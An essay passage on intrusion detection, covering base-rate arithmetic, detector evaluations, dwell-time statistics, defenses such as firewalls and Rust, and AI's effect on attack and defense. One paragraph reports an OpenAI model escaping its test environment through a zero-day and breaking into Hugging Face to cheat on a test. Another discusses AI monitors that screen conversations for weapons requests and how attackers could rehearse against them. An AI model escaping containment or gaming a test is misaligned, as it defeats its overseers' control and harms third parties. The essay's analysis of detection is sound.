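Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how good such a system has to be. He imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users whose computers produce a million audit records a day. Intruders strike twice a day and leave traces in ten records each time, so 20 records in a million belong to intrusions. Suppose the detector flags 70 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others. If I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that it sets off an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

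P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

= (0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.58

The detector flags 14 of the 20 intrusion records and about 10 harmless ones, so about 14 out of 24 alarms, or 58 percent, are real.

Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 1,000. It produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside the same 14 real ones, so only about 1.4 percent of its alarms are real. Catching all 20 intrusion records would raise that figure only to 2 percent. Cutting false alarms to 1 in a million innocent records would raise it to 93 percent, even if the detector still missed 30 percent of intrusion records.

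People tend to neglect how rare a thing is when they judge a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The rarity of intrusions also makes overall accuracy a nearly worthless measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 percent of the office's records correctly.

The office has one security officer, who also has other duties. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms an officer in that position would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He didn't expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records and the number of intrusions was unlikely to grow as quickly.

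Axelsson admitted that his starting figures were assumptions, and his calculation looks worst for a defender who must act on every alarm separately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between responding to every signal and ignoring them all. Further evidence can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose a second detector, as good as the one that produced 14 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, checks those alarms independently. It keeps about 10 of the real ones and only 1 of the false ones, so an alarm that both detectors raise is real about 91 percent of the time. But the pair catches only 49 percent of intrusion records. These figures also assume that the detectors' mistakes are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a nightly backup that copies every file in the company can look like theft to both.

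### Attackers and artificial traffic

These detection rates also hold only if attackers do nothing to avoid the detector. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham explained why network monitors were easy to fool. A monitor has to predict how the receiving computer will interpret traffic, but computers differ in how they handle messages that arrive in pieces, out of order or damaged. An attacker can exploit these differences so that the monitor reconstructs something harmless while the target receives the attack. Attackers can also overload the monitor so that it misses traffic the network still delivers. All four commercial products that Ptacek and Newsham tested had serious weaknesses of this kind. Developers later built monitors that imitate the computers they protect, but these monitors need an up-to-date record of what those computers are.

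DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the first large comparisons of detectors in 1998 and 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a simulated network, filled it with artificial traffic modeled on an Air Force base, and launched attacks on it. In 1998 the best systems caught between 63 and 93 percent of the older attacks, which their developers had seen in training data, while raising ten false alarms a day. They missed roughly half of the new attacks. The 1999 round added stealthier attacks and Windows machines, and the detectors again did poorly on attacks that were new to them.

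John McHugh, a security researcher, published a critique of both rounds in 2000. His most damaging point was that nobody had shown the artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks contain many broken programs and badly configured machines that behave strangely even when no one is attacking. Axelsson suspected a similar flaw, because the laboratory varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the background traffic. This would favor detectors that define normal use too narrowly. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that a counter carried by every packet took certain values only in the 1999 attacks. A detector could therefore score well by reading the counter, without detecting any feature of the attack itself.

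Researchers kept using the DARPA data for years anyway, partly because companies rarely share records of their own traffic. By 2010 they had published many machine-learning detectors with impressive scores, yet network operators mostly used signatures. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson offered an explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is best at recognizing more of what it has already seen, while anomaly detection requires it to find things it has no examples of. Mistakes also do more harm than in most uses of machine learning. A bookseller loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong novel, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. And a detector that reports only that some traffic is unusual leaves the analyst with most of the job, which is working out whether the traffic is an attack. Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning,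 but they advised researchers to give it narrow tasks and to find out what a detector had learned before trusting its score.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Organizations have nonetheless become much faster at finding intruders, at least according to the longest series of figures available. Mandiant, which investigates breaches and is now owned by Google, publishes the median number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Its *M-Trends* report on 2011 gave a median of 416 days. The median had fallen to 146 days by 2015 (Bruneau, 2016, *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report*) and reached a low of 10 in 2023.

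| Year | 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median days undetected | 416 | 146 | 101 | 56 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Victims also rely less on outsiders to tell them about intrusions. In 2011 only 6 percent found the intrusion themselves. In 2025, 52 percent did, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

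Ransomware complicates this success because attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment. If seven intrusions last 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 days, the median is 40. If four ransomware attacks that each end with a ransom note on day five are added, the median falls to 20, even though defenders haven't found any intruder sooner. According to Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024), 70 percent of ransomware victims in 2023 learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organization, and in 76 percent of those cases that was the attacker. So about 53 percent of all ransomware victims that year learned of the intrusion from the attacker. By 2025 that share was 44 percent, which is better but still doesn't show that detection works well.

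Ransomware explains only part of the improvement, because other intrusions have also become shorter. SecurityWeek reported 2020 medians of 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for all other intrusions, and Dark Reading reported that the median for other intrusions fell to 36 days in 2021. The 2011 investigations, which mainly concerned organized crime and economic espionage, had a median of 416 days, about nine times the 2020 figure for non-ransomware intrusions. Ransomware does account for much of the difference between that 45-day figure and the overall 2020 median of 24 days.

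The drop in detection time looks smaller for the intruders who most want to stay hidden. In 2025 the median time to detection was 122 days, both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote technology jobs under false identities. That is about 70 percent below the 2011 median, which also includes criminals, but it is still plenty of time to steal a company's designs.

Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody discovers and hires it to investigate. Better detection can therefore make the figures look worse, because a company that discovers a spy who arrived three years ago adds a three-year intrusion to the figures for the year of discovery. The recent rise from 10 days to 14 may partly reflect such discoveries. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, suggests that attackers have also become better at evading defenses.

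Detecting intruders sooner helps only if defenders find them before they reach their objectives. Mandiant employs its own hackers to test clients' defenses, and Kutscher (2024), in *M-Trends 2024*, wrote that they needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, while the median intruder had ten days before being detected. Attackers can also respond to better detection by working faster. In an interview for TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024), Nick Richard, a senior manager at Mandiant, offered this as an explanation for why the median time to detect ransomware intrusions fell from nine days to five in 2023. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a partner. The median time for that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an intrusion that triggers only a minor alert may become serious before an analyst investigates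 it.

Attackers also respond by disabling the detector. Most large organizations now run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches programs on each computer and can stop suspicious ones. Criminals have built tools to switch it off. In August 2024 the security company Sophos described one, EDRKillShifter, that installs a legitimate but flawed driver and uses the driver's deep access to the machine to shut down security software. It failed in the attack Sophos investigated, but ransomware gangs wouldn't keep supplying such tools to their partners if they never worked. Intruders also erase logs, so Mandiant advises clients to send copies elsewhere immediately and to treat an unexpected stop in logging as an alarm.

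Spies often avoid EDR by hiding in routers and other network equipment that can't run it. In SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* (2024), Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant said attackers had moved there because they knew EDR was very good. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies lasting access to this equipment, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, nearly as long as the median intrusion in 2011. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover the intrusion, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

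Monitoring has therefore made it harder for intruders to hide on ordinary computers, but it has also pushed the most capable ones onto equipment that nobody monitors. The first effect is a real gain, but defenders keep it only by paying for analysts and extending their monitoring to each new hiding place. The gain also came late, since 24 years after Denning published her model, Mandiant found that 94 percent of victims still learned of the intruder from someone else.

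### Does AI favor the detector?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that AI will improve the defenders' position. Attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and he thinks language models are good at detection and bad at deception. Models find patterns in large amounts of data, but they struggle to invent something that will fool a careful opponent. They also make things up, which can ruin a delicate operation. AI therefore makes attackers faster but not much more likely to succeed, while it helps defenders with both speed and success. Maschmeyer expects the defenders' advantage to grow as the stakes rise, because the largest organizations have the most data for their models to learn from. Small organizations without good defenses would fare worse, since AI makes simple attacks easy to carry out.

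His main example is a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Chinese state hackers used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. It relied mostly on well-known tools that a good defender can recognize. He also considers a break-in at the Mexican government, in which hackers guided AI models through more than 1,000 prompts and took 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government without AI.

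Maschmeyer's article appeared on April 8, 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The exploits that model wrote weaken his claim that models can't produce original ones, but a model may be good at breaking in and still bad at staying hidden. He makes this point himself in a later essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment through a zero-day and broken into the AI company Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test. It took 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute, and Hugging Face noticed almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. The case shows that a noisy intruder gets caught, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would do if its operators wanted it to be quiet, since OpenAI hadn't asked this one to break in.

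The strongest objection to Maschmeyer is that deceiving a detector doesn't take much creativity. An attacker can use a stolen password and behave as its owner would, or keep altering a program until a copy of the defender's product stops flagging it, as Kyle Avery's small model did. Models are good at that kind of trial and error. Meanwhile the defender has to detect intrusions among vastly more innocent events, and Axelsson's calculation applies to AI detectors too. Maschmeyer counts a large organization's data as an advantage, but every extra innocent record is another chance of a false alarm. His theory holds only if AI lowers the false-alarm rate faster than attackers learn to look innocent, and models' general ability to find patterns doesn't establish whether it will.

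Maschmeyer's argument depends on both sides adopting AI, defenders patching the flaws it finds, and AI development not moving to designs without the present models' weaknesses. In the later essay he expects attackers to have the advantage in the short term, because many defenders will be slow to adopt AI. Even Hugging Face had trouble using Anthropic's models to analyze the break-in, because their safeguards against misuse blocked the work. It turned to Chinese open-weight models instead.

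### Watching for rare, serious events

Protective AI often has to solve the same problem as an intrusion detector, for example when an AI company screens conversations for people who want help making a biological weapon. Suppose 10 of 10 million daily conversations are real attempts. A fast model that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 innocent conversation in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. The company couldn't reasonably report everyone the model flagged to the police.

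It could have a slower, more capable model read every flagged conversation. If that model kept 90 percent of the real attempts and only 1 percent of the false alarms, about 19 conversations a day would reach a human, and nearly half of them would be real. A language model can read the context and explain why something looks dangerous, work that used to take up most of an analyst's time. This may be the best reason to expect AI to do better than the detectors Sommer and Paxson criticized. But the benefit shrinks if both models make the same mistakes, or if attackers can practice against them in private.

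A company that began monitoring early could measure false alarms on real conversations and reduce them before many dangerous users arrived. Measuring how many dangerous users it missed would be much harder, because it would have few real cases to learn from. It would have to stage attacks, as Lincoln Laboratory did, and might train its detector to recognize features that only staged attacks have.

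The monitor would also have to be quick. A company can survive finding a data thief after 14 days, but if the harm takes an hour and can't be undone, an alarm the next day is too late to prevent it. In that case the company would have to let the monitor block people before any human had checked, and every false alarm would stop an innocent person's work.

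## Defenses that removed a whole kind of attack

The fastest worms spread too quickly for people to stop them, even with an instant alarm. Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. In August 2003, seven months after Slammer, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers. Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer and another 26 days before Blaster, but many machines didn't have them. Microsoft later estimated that Blaster alone had infected at least 8 million computers.

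Some defenses remove something that a whole family of attacks depends on, such as an open connection or a convenient feature, so they don't have to recognize an attack to stop it. If any defenses have given defenders a lasting advantage, these are the best candidates.

### The firewall

Every Windows PC in 2003 ran services that waited for messages from other computers, and most home users had no need for them. The Blaster worm sent its exploit to one internet address after another and infected any vulnerable machine that received it, without the owner doing anything. A firewall can drop incoming messages that the computer didn't request. The flaw is still there, but the exploit can't reach it, so this works even for flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

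Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft shipped it switched off, partly because it could interfere with other software. After Blaster, Microsoft put much of its effort into Service Pack 2, a free XP update released in August 2004 that turned the firewall on by default.

A worm that picks addresses at random initially spreads at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. If firewalls protected nine out of ten of those machines, a worm as fast as Slammer would double every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. If both worms kept up their initial pace, the original would reach 75,000 machines in about two minutes, and the slowed one would reach the 7,500 unprotected machines in about 18 minutes. Firewalls would therefore protect most machines, but the slower worm would still spread too fast for people to protect the rest.

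The next large worm, Zotob, allows a rough comparison. In August 2005 it hit Windows 2000 machines at several large American news organizations, but an attacker without a valid login couldn't use the same flaw against XP with Service Pack 2. In a 2019 talk summarized in PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Microsoft security engineer Matt Miller listed the default firewall among the changes that had stopped worms from being a regular event. The firewall probably wasn't the only cause. Home routers, which also block unrequested connections, became common in the same years, and criminals who wanted to make money had reasons to avoid outbreaks that drew attention.

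Big worm outbreaks, which had once come months apart, now came years apart. Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008 through another Windows flaw, and WannaCry followed in 2017. That slowdown is close to a durable advantage. The defense had also existed for two years before Blaster, but Microsoft didn't use that head start.

### AutoRun

Conficker soon gained a second way to spread, by USB stick. When someone plugged in a stick, a Windows feature called AutoRun read a small file on it and ran the program that the file named, or offered to run it. This made software easier to install, but it also let malware copy itself onto any stick used in an infected PC and then run on the next computer. According to The Register (2011), malware had been abusing AutoRun for more than a decade.

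Microsoft (2009) decided to disable AutoRun for USB sticks in Windows 7 after seeing a marked increase in abuse. It kept AutoRun for CDs because malware usually can't write itself onto one. Microsoft made the same change available for XP and Vista that year, but users had to find it themselves. In February 2011, it began offering the change through Windows Update, and later installed it automatically.

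The effect was large and quick. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59 percent on XP and 74 percent on Vista compared with 2010. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reported declines since January ranging from 62 percent on the newest version of XP to 82 percent on the newest version of Vista.

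The update did not affect XP machines still on Service Pack 2, which no longer received updates, or Windows 7 machines, which already had the change, so they serve as a rough control group. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported that infection rates on both had barely moved. A general lull in malware would have lowered those rates too, so the update almost certainly caused most of the drop. Cluley's *Microsoft says ‘Good riddance’ to USB Autorun* repeated Microsoft figures showing that, before the update, XP users had been nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch this kind of malware.

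Microsoft also noticed that infection attempts fell immediately on PCs that its antivirus software was already protecting. Its program manager Holly Stewart compared this to a reduction in secondhand smoke. Kephart's epidemic model would predict the drop, because fewer infected PCs means fewer infected USB sticks. Somewhat oddly, the old XP machines didn't benefit as well, perhaps because their owners mostly swapped sticks with one another.

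Attackers still had other routes. Conficker could guess passwords, and eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising* reported that web attacks made up seven of the ten most common threats to corporate users by late 2012. It looks like attackers switched methods, though web attacks were growing for other reasons too. Microsoft gained a lasting advantage against AutoRun malware that needed almost no upkeep, but only after ten years of abuse. Two of those years passed between Microsoft making the fix available and delivering it to everyone.

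### Office macros

Macro attacks took much longer to stop. A macro is a small program inside a document, and many businesses use macros to automate spreadsheets. Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in Word documents in 1995. Microsoft responded with a warning, and later versions of Office kept macros off until the reader clicked a button to enable them. Attackers then wrote documents that persuaded people to click the button.

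In 2022, Microsoft began removing the button that enables macros from documents that come from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that people download. Office blocks macros in documents with this label, according to NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity center. To run them, a reader must save the file and remove the label by hand. Companies could keep using macros in their own internal documents.

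The email security company Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using the most common type of macro in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reported that campaigns using container files (archives and disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent over the same months. Attackers used containers because the label on the outer file did not always carry over to the document inside.

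Microsoft had barely begun rolling out the block by June 2022, and its plans were briefly confused in July. Many attackers must therefore have moved away from macros because of the announcement. That complicates any before-and-after comparison, but the decline continued. IBM's X-Force team saw 93 percent less spam with macro documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after March.

Attackers found no comparable replacement for macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who used to repeat predictable methods and now constantly test new ones, copying whichever group has found something that works. Microsoft closed the disk-image loophole in late 2022, and attackers soon sent out a wave of malicious OneNote files. This experimenting takes time, and less skilled attackers may struggle to keep up.

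However, total harm did not clearly fall after the block. Microsoft ended a 27-year-old method of attack, but many of the people who had used it continued their attacks. Ransomware gangs had often used macros to get their first foothold, yet the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments in 2023, a record at the time. Payments might have been higher without the block.

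### Memory errors

Slammer and Blaster both exploited memory errors, which are much harder to eliminate than AutoRun or macro attacks because no single feature causes them. C and C++ leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name and then copies in 120 without checking the length. The extra 20 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses those bytes can take control of the program. Another common mistake is using a block of memory after releasing it, when the program may already have stored something else there.

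Memory errors account for about 70 percent of the flaws Microsoft patches each year, according to slides by Miller (2020). The slides give similar proportions for Apple's systems and about 90 percent for Android. They also include a memory error that Miller introduced into the core of Windows in 2016, so expertise isn't enough to prevent these errors.

For years, software companies mostly left the errors in place and made them harder to exploit. Windows XP Service Pack 2 introduced a protection that stops the processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Attackers responded by reusing pieces of code already in the program. Windows Vista then loaded code at random positions to hide those pieces, so attackers looked for a second flaw that would reveal the positions. Later protections restricted where a program could jump next, or confined it to a sandbox that attackers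 needed another flaw to escape. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes how easy exploits of a single flaw gave way to chains of several that were harder to build.

These protections did much more against mass attacks than against targeted ones. Vista chose among 256 positions for each code library, so a blind guess had a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. If a worm would otherwise spread from each infected machine to 100 others, allowing it one guess per target would cut that to about 0.4 on average, and the worm would die out. A spy targeting one ministry, however, can spend months looking for the second flaw.

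The published figures fit this pattern. According to Weston's *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (2016), attackers had exploited 61 of the 218 serious flaws that Microsoft patched in 2010 (28 percent) by 30 days after the patch. For flaws patched in 2015, the figure was 18 of 414 (4 percent). Born City's *Microsoft analysis* (2019) reports that the share was 2 to 3 percent by the time of Miller's 2019 talk.

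Part of that decline occurred because Microsoft patched nearly twice as many flaws in 2015. If attackers had still exploited 61 flaws that year, the share would have dropped to 15 percent. But the number of exploited flaws also fell by 70 percent, which the larger total can't explain.

It isn't clear how much credit built-in protections deserve. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* sorts the company's most severe flaws, those that let an attacker run code remotely, by when the first exploit appeared. Between 2010 and 2013, the number first exploited after a patch was released fell from 53 to 7, while the number exploited before a patch existed (zero-days) fell only from 17 to 13. Making exploits harder to write should have reduced both, so faster updating probably explains much of the decline in exploits after a patch, and Microsoft gives it part of the credit.

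Stone (2020), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, warns that these counts include only exploits somebody detected. The counts also leave out other companies' software. In 2015, when Microsoft's figures looked good, a favorite target of attackers was Adobe's Flash Player, which ran inside most browsers.

### Languages that prevent the errors

In the talk, Miller also called for safer programming languages, which prevent most memory errors. Rust, the one that big technology companies have adopted most widely for this kind of work, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. If a program tries to access the 120th item in a list of 100, Rust stops the program instead of reading or overwriting whatever lies beyond the list. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which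 they need for jobs such as controlling hardware.

Google began using Rust for new parts of Android without trying to rewrite all the old ones. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). They fell even though most of the old code remained, because much of the danger had come from new code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20 percent of Android's flaws for the first time in 2025.

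Google estimates that its C and C++ code has historically contained about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, it has found one, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, or 5,000 times fewer. An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, but chance alone can't explain the gap. Even if the expected number was between five and six and Google was lucky to find only one, the rate would still be about 900 times lower. A more serious problem is that researchers and attackers have been searching the older code for much longer, so more flaws in the Rust code may come to light.

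Rust also seems to save Google work. For medium and large changes, Android's developers undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and they spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust. A defense that takes less work to maintain than what it replaced easily passes the spending part of the test for durable advantage. But Google's numbers measure flaws, not attacks. Criminals who target phones often trick people into installing a malicious app, which works whatever language Android's own code is in.

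Being early didn't help much here either. The computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled that his company's compiler checked for out-of-range memory access in the 1960s, and that customers wanted to keep the checks even when he offered to let them turn them off. The Morris worm exploited this kind of error in 1988. Defenders had a head start of more than twenty years, but the industry built its operating systems in C, which was fast and didn't check for out-of-range access.

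### What AI does to the price

Replacing the old code mainly takes labor, and AI may make that labor much cheaper. In *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a nonprofit that would use AI to translate important open-source software into Rust. The nonprofit would aim to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for $100 million, starting with widely used code that has few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation.

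IFP expects this to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Preventing one flaw is therefore worth

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000,

and savings of $2 billion imply about 74,000 prevented flaws. Nearly nine-tenths of the value comes from the assumed rate of exploitation. If attackers exploited only 0.05 percent, each flaw would be worth $5,400 to prevent and the project would save $400 million, which is still four times its cost. The savings would shrink further if attackers denied a memory error simply used something else, a possibility IFP acknowledges.

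Less than a year later, a real project came in well below that price. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account also serves as advertising for Anthropic.

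Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, is written in a different language from the code being translated, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. All of them passed after 11 days.

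The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. At $250,000 per engineer, AI cut the cost to less than a quarter and the time to about 3 percent. The time saved mattered more, because Sumner couldn't have stopped improving Bun for a year and would never have attempted the rewrite by hand.

In February, Kling (2026) announced in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the Ladybird web browser is also moving parts of its C++ code to Rust. Its developers had rejected Rust in 2024 because it didn't suit their C++ style of programming.

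Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, calls the Bun project a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves, and notes that outsiders counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the new code. Sumner estimates that about 4 percent of the code is inside such blocks, most of them a single line, and expects the number to fall. The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs that the tests hadn't caught. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished program. Another made an old mistake reachable, but Rust stopped the program before it could write past the end of a list.

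Bun still depends on large components in C and C++, including the engine that runs JavaScript. A typical small open-source library doesn't have tests like Bun's, or an author who knows every part of it and can watch the models for 11 days. So 31 cents a line is probably too low an estimate for much of IFP's list, at least with the models of mid-2026. But the cost per line would have to more than triple to reach IFP's budget.

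Cheaper labor would have made little difference in the earlier cases, because Microsoft could have turned on the firewall in 2001 or blocked macros in the 1990s with very little programming. It hesitated because customers relied on what these changes would break, and the AutoRun update did stop some USB products from offering to install their software. AI could help by finding out in advance which customers a change would affect and by repairing their software, but someone would still have to decide that the protection justified the remaining complaints.

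### Defenses that don't have to be fast

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, disputes a claim often made in the case for protective AI, that defenders will need AI to keep up if attackers use it to move faster than people can respond. In the September 2026 MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that attacks have been automated since the Morris worm, and that a language model is very slow compared with a program like Slammer.

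Faster detection may also help little if the response is slow. By CrowdStrike's figures, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to another one or to a more powerful account. A company that needs 30 minutes to agree on a response and carry it out would be too late to stop an intruder moving at that speed, even if an AI raised the alarm within a millisecond. In many companies the response takes days, because the people who watch for alarms don't have the authority to shut anything down.

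Hutchins would rather remove what the intruder is looking for. When an administrator logs in to a PC remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled form of the password in memory, and an intruder who copies it can use it to log in elsewhere. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps these scrambled passwords in a separate area that the main operating system can't read. Another Windows feature gives every machine a different administrator password, so a password stolen from one doesn't work on the others. Companies can also stop employees' PCs from connecting directly to one another, since few of them need to. Like the firewall, these measures work equally well against human attackers and faster automated ones.

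He does want some automatic responses. Software can disconnect a PC as soon as it detects someone copying stored passwords, because innocent users almost never do that. Acting only on the least ambiguous alerts avoids the problem of false alarms, and an employee who loses access by mistake can get it back.

Hutchins is less convincing about how little attackers gain from AI. He cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completely took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, even though nobody was defending the network. But the institute also found that the model did better with more computing power and hadn't reached a limit, and models have improved since. He also says that most criminals he can observe haven't adopted generative AI, but that may soon change.

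Hutchins's argument about defense doesn't depend on those claims. If the most reliable protections work no matter how fast an attack moves, defenders don't need to win a race to build faster AI responders. They may still want AI for the dull work of putting these protections in place. Most of the measures he recommends are years old, and organizations neglect them because they take time and disrupt people's work.

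### Old machines, suppliers and people

A redesign protects only those who adopt it. According to the security company Duo, Miller found that only about 40 percent of Windows zero-day exploits between 2015 and 2019 worked against the newest version. People using older versions got much less protection from the same defensive work. Hospitals and factories may keep a computer for twenty years because the software that controls an expensive device won't run on anything newer. Even if AI rewrote every important library next year, the old copies would stay on those computers until someone replaced them.

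Better languages also don't stop malicious code that works as its author intended. In 2024, the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer and had then hidden a back door in it. Rust's compiler would not have flagged the back door. A large effort to rewrite open-source libraries would even create openings for similar attacks, since maintainers would have to accept huge amounts of code they hadn't written.

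Many attackers now target people, as Miller acknowledges in the slides, and redesign can help against these attacks too. A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity to a website, and its response is valid only for that site's real address. If an employee tries to log in to a fake site, the thief gets nothing that works on the real one. Google began requiring the keys in early 2017. In July 2018, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that none of the company's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then.

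Companies also need a procedure for employees who lose their keys, and attackers can exploit it. In 2023, criminals reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and pretending to be an employee. MGM estimated that the attack cost it about $100 million.

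## Whether finding flaws first uses them up

Most old code will stay in use for years before anyone rewrites it, and until then its developers have to find and patch the flaws one at a time. A patch stops an attack only if some attacker would have found and used that particular flaw. If a program has ten flaws and a defender fixes eight, the next one an attacker would have found is probably among them, but if it has a million, the defender can fix thousands and the attacker will almost certainly find a different one.

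Dan Geer, chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, built a proposal on this distinction at the 2014 Black Hat conference. He wanted the US government to buy up software flaws at ten times what anyone else offered and publish them all. He said the plan made sense only if flaws were sparse, since removing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has six but not if it has six thousand. The security writer Bruce Schneier raised the same question that year about the National Security Agency's choice between reporting the flaws it found and keeping them for spying. If flaws are dense, American and Chinese spies mostly find different ones, so reporting the American finds would leave the Chinese with most of theirs.

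### A thousand flaws or a million

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (2001) had already given a numerical example of the case where flaws are dense. His attacker, Paddy, works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year looking for flaws. The army's defender, Brian, has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

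Suppose it takes M hours on average to find any given flaw, and every hour of searching has the same small chance of success. After H hours, the chance that a searcher has found a given flaw is

1 − exp(−H/M).

Anderson assumed Windows had a million flaws and set M at a billion hours. The table compares that program with one that has a thousand flaws, each a thousand times easier to find.

| | Dense | Sparse |
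|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the program | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Average hours to find a given flaw | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Flaws Paddy finds in 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Flaws Brian finds in 10 million hours | about 10,000 | nearly all 1,000 |
| Chance that Brian has found Paddy's flaw | 1% | over 99.99% |

Paddy does equally well against both programs. Brian works ten thousand times as many hours, but his work is almost useless against the first program and almost perfectly effective against the second. At the start, neither man can tell which program he is searching, because both yield about one flaw per thousand hours. They can tell only later, when flaws start turning up more slowly in the second program, which has fewer of them.

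Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 flaws and have a 10 percent chance of finding Paddy's, but both figures are ten times what his inputs give. He also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's flaw after ten years, but his chance by then would still be just under 10 percent. These mistakes overstate the defender's chances, so correcting them strengthens Anderson's conclusion that attack is easier than defense.

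Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of the flaws affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but together they still work far fewer hours than Brian. A new compiler might remove a large share of the serious flaws at once, much as memory-safe languages do. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, though Anderson doubted that the big software companies would accept the inconvenience to other developers.

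The formula treats all flaws as equally hard to find and all searchers as independent. Real searchers use similar tools and start with the same risky-looking code, so they should find the same flaws more often than the formula implies.

### Do the finds slow down?

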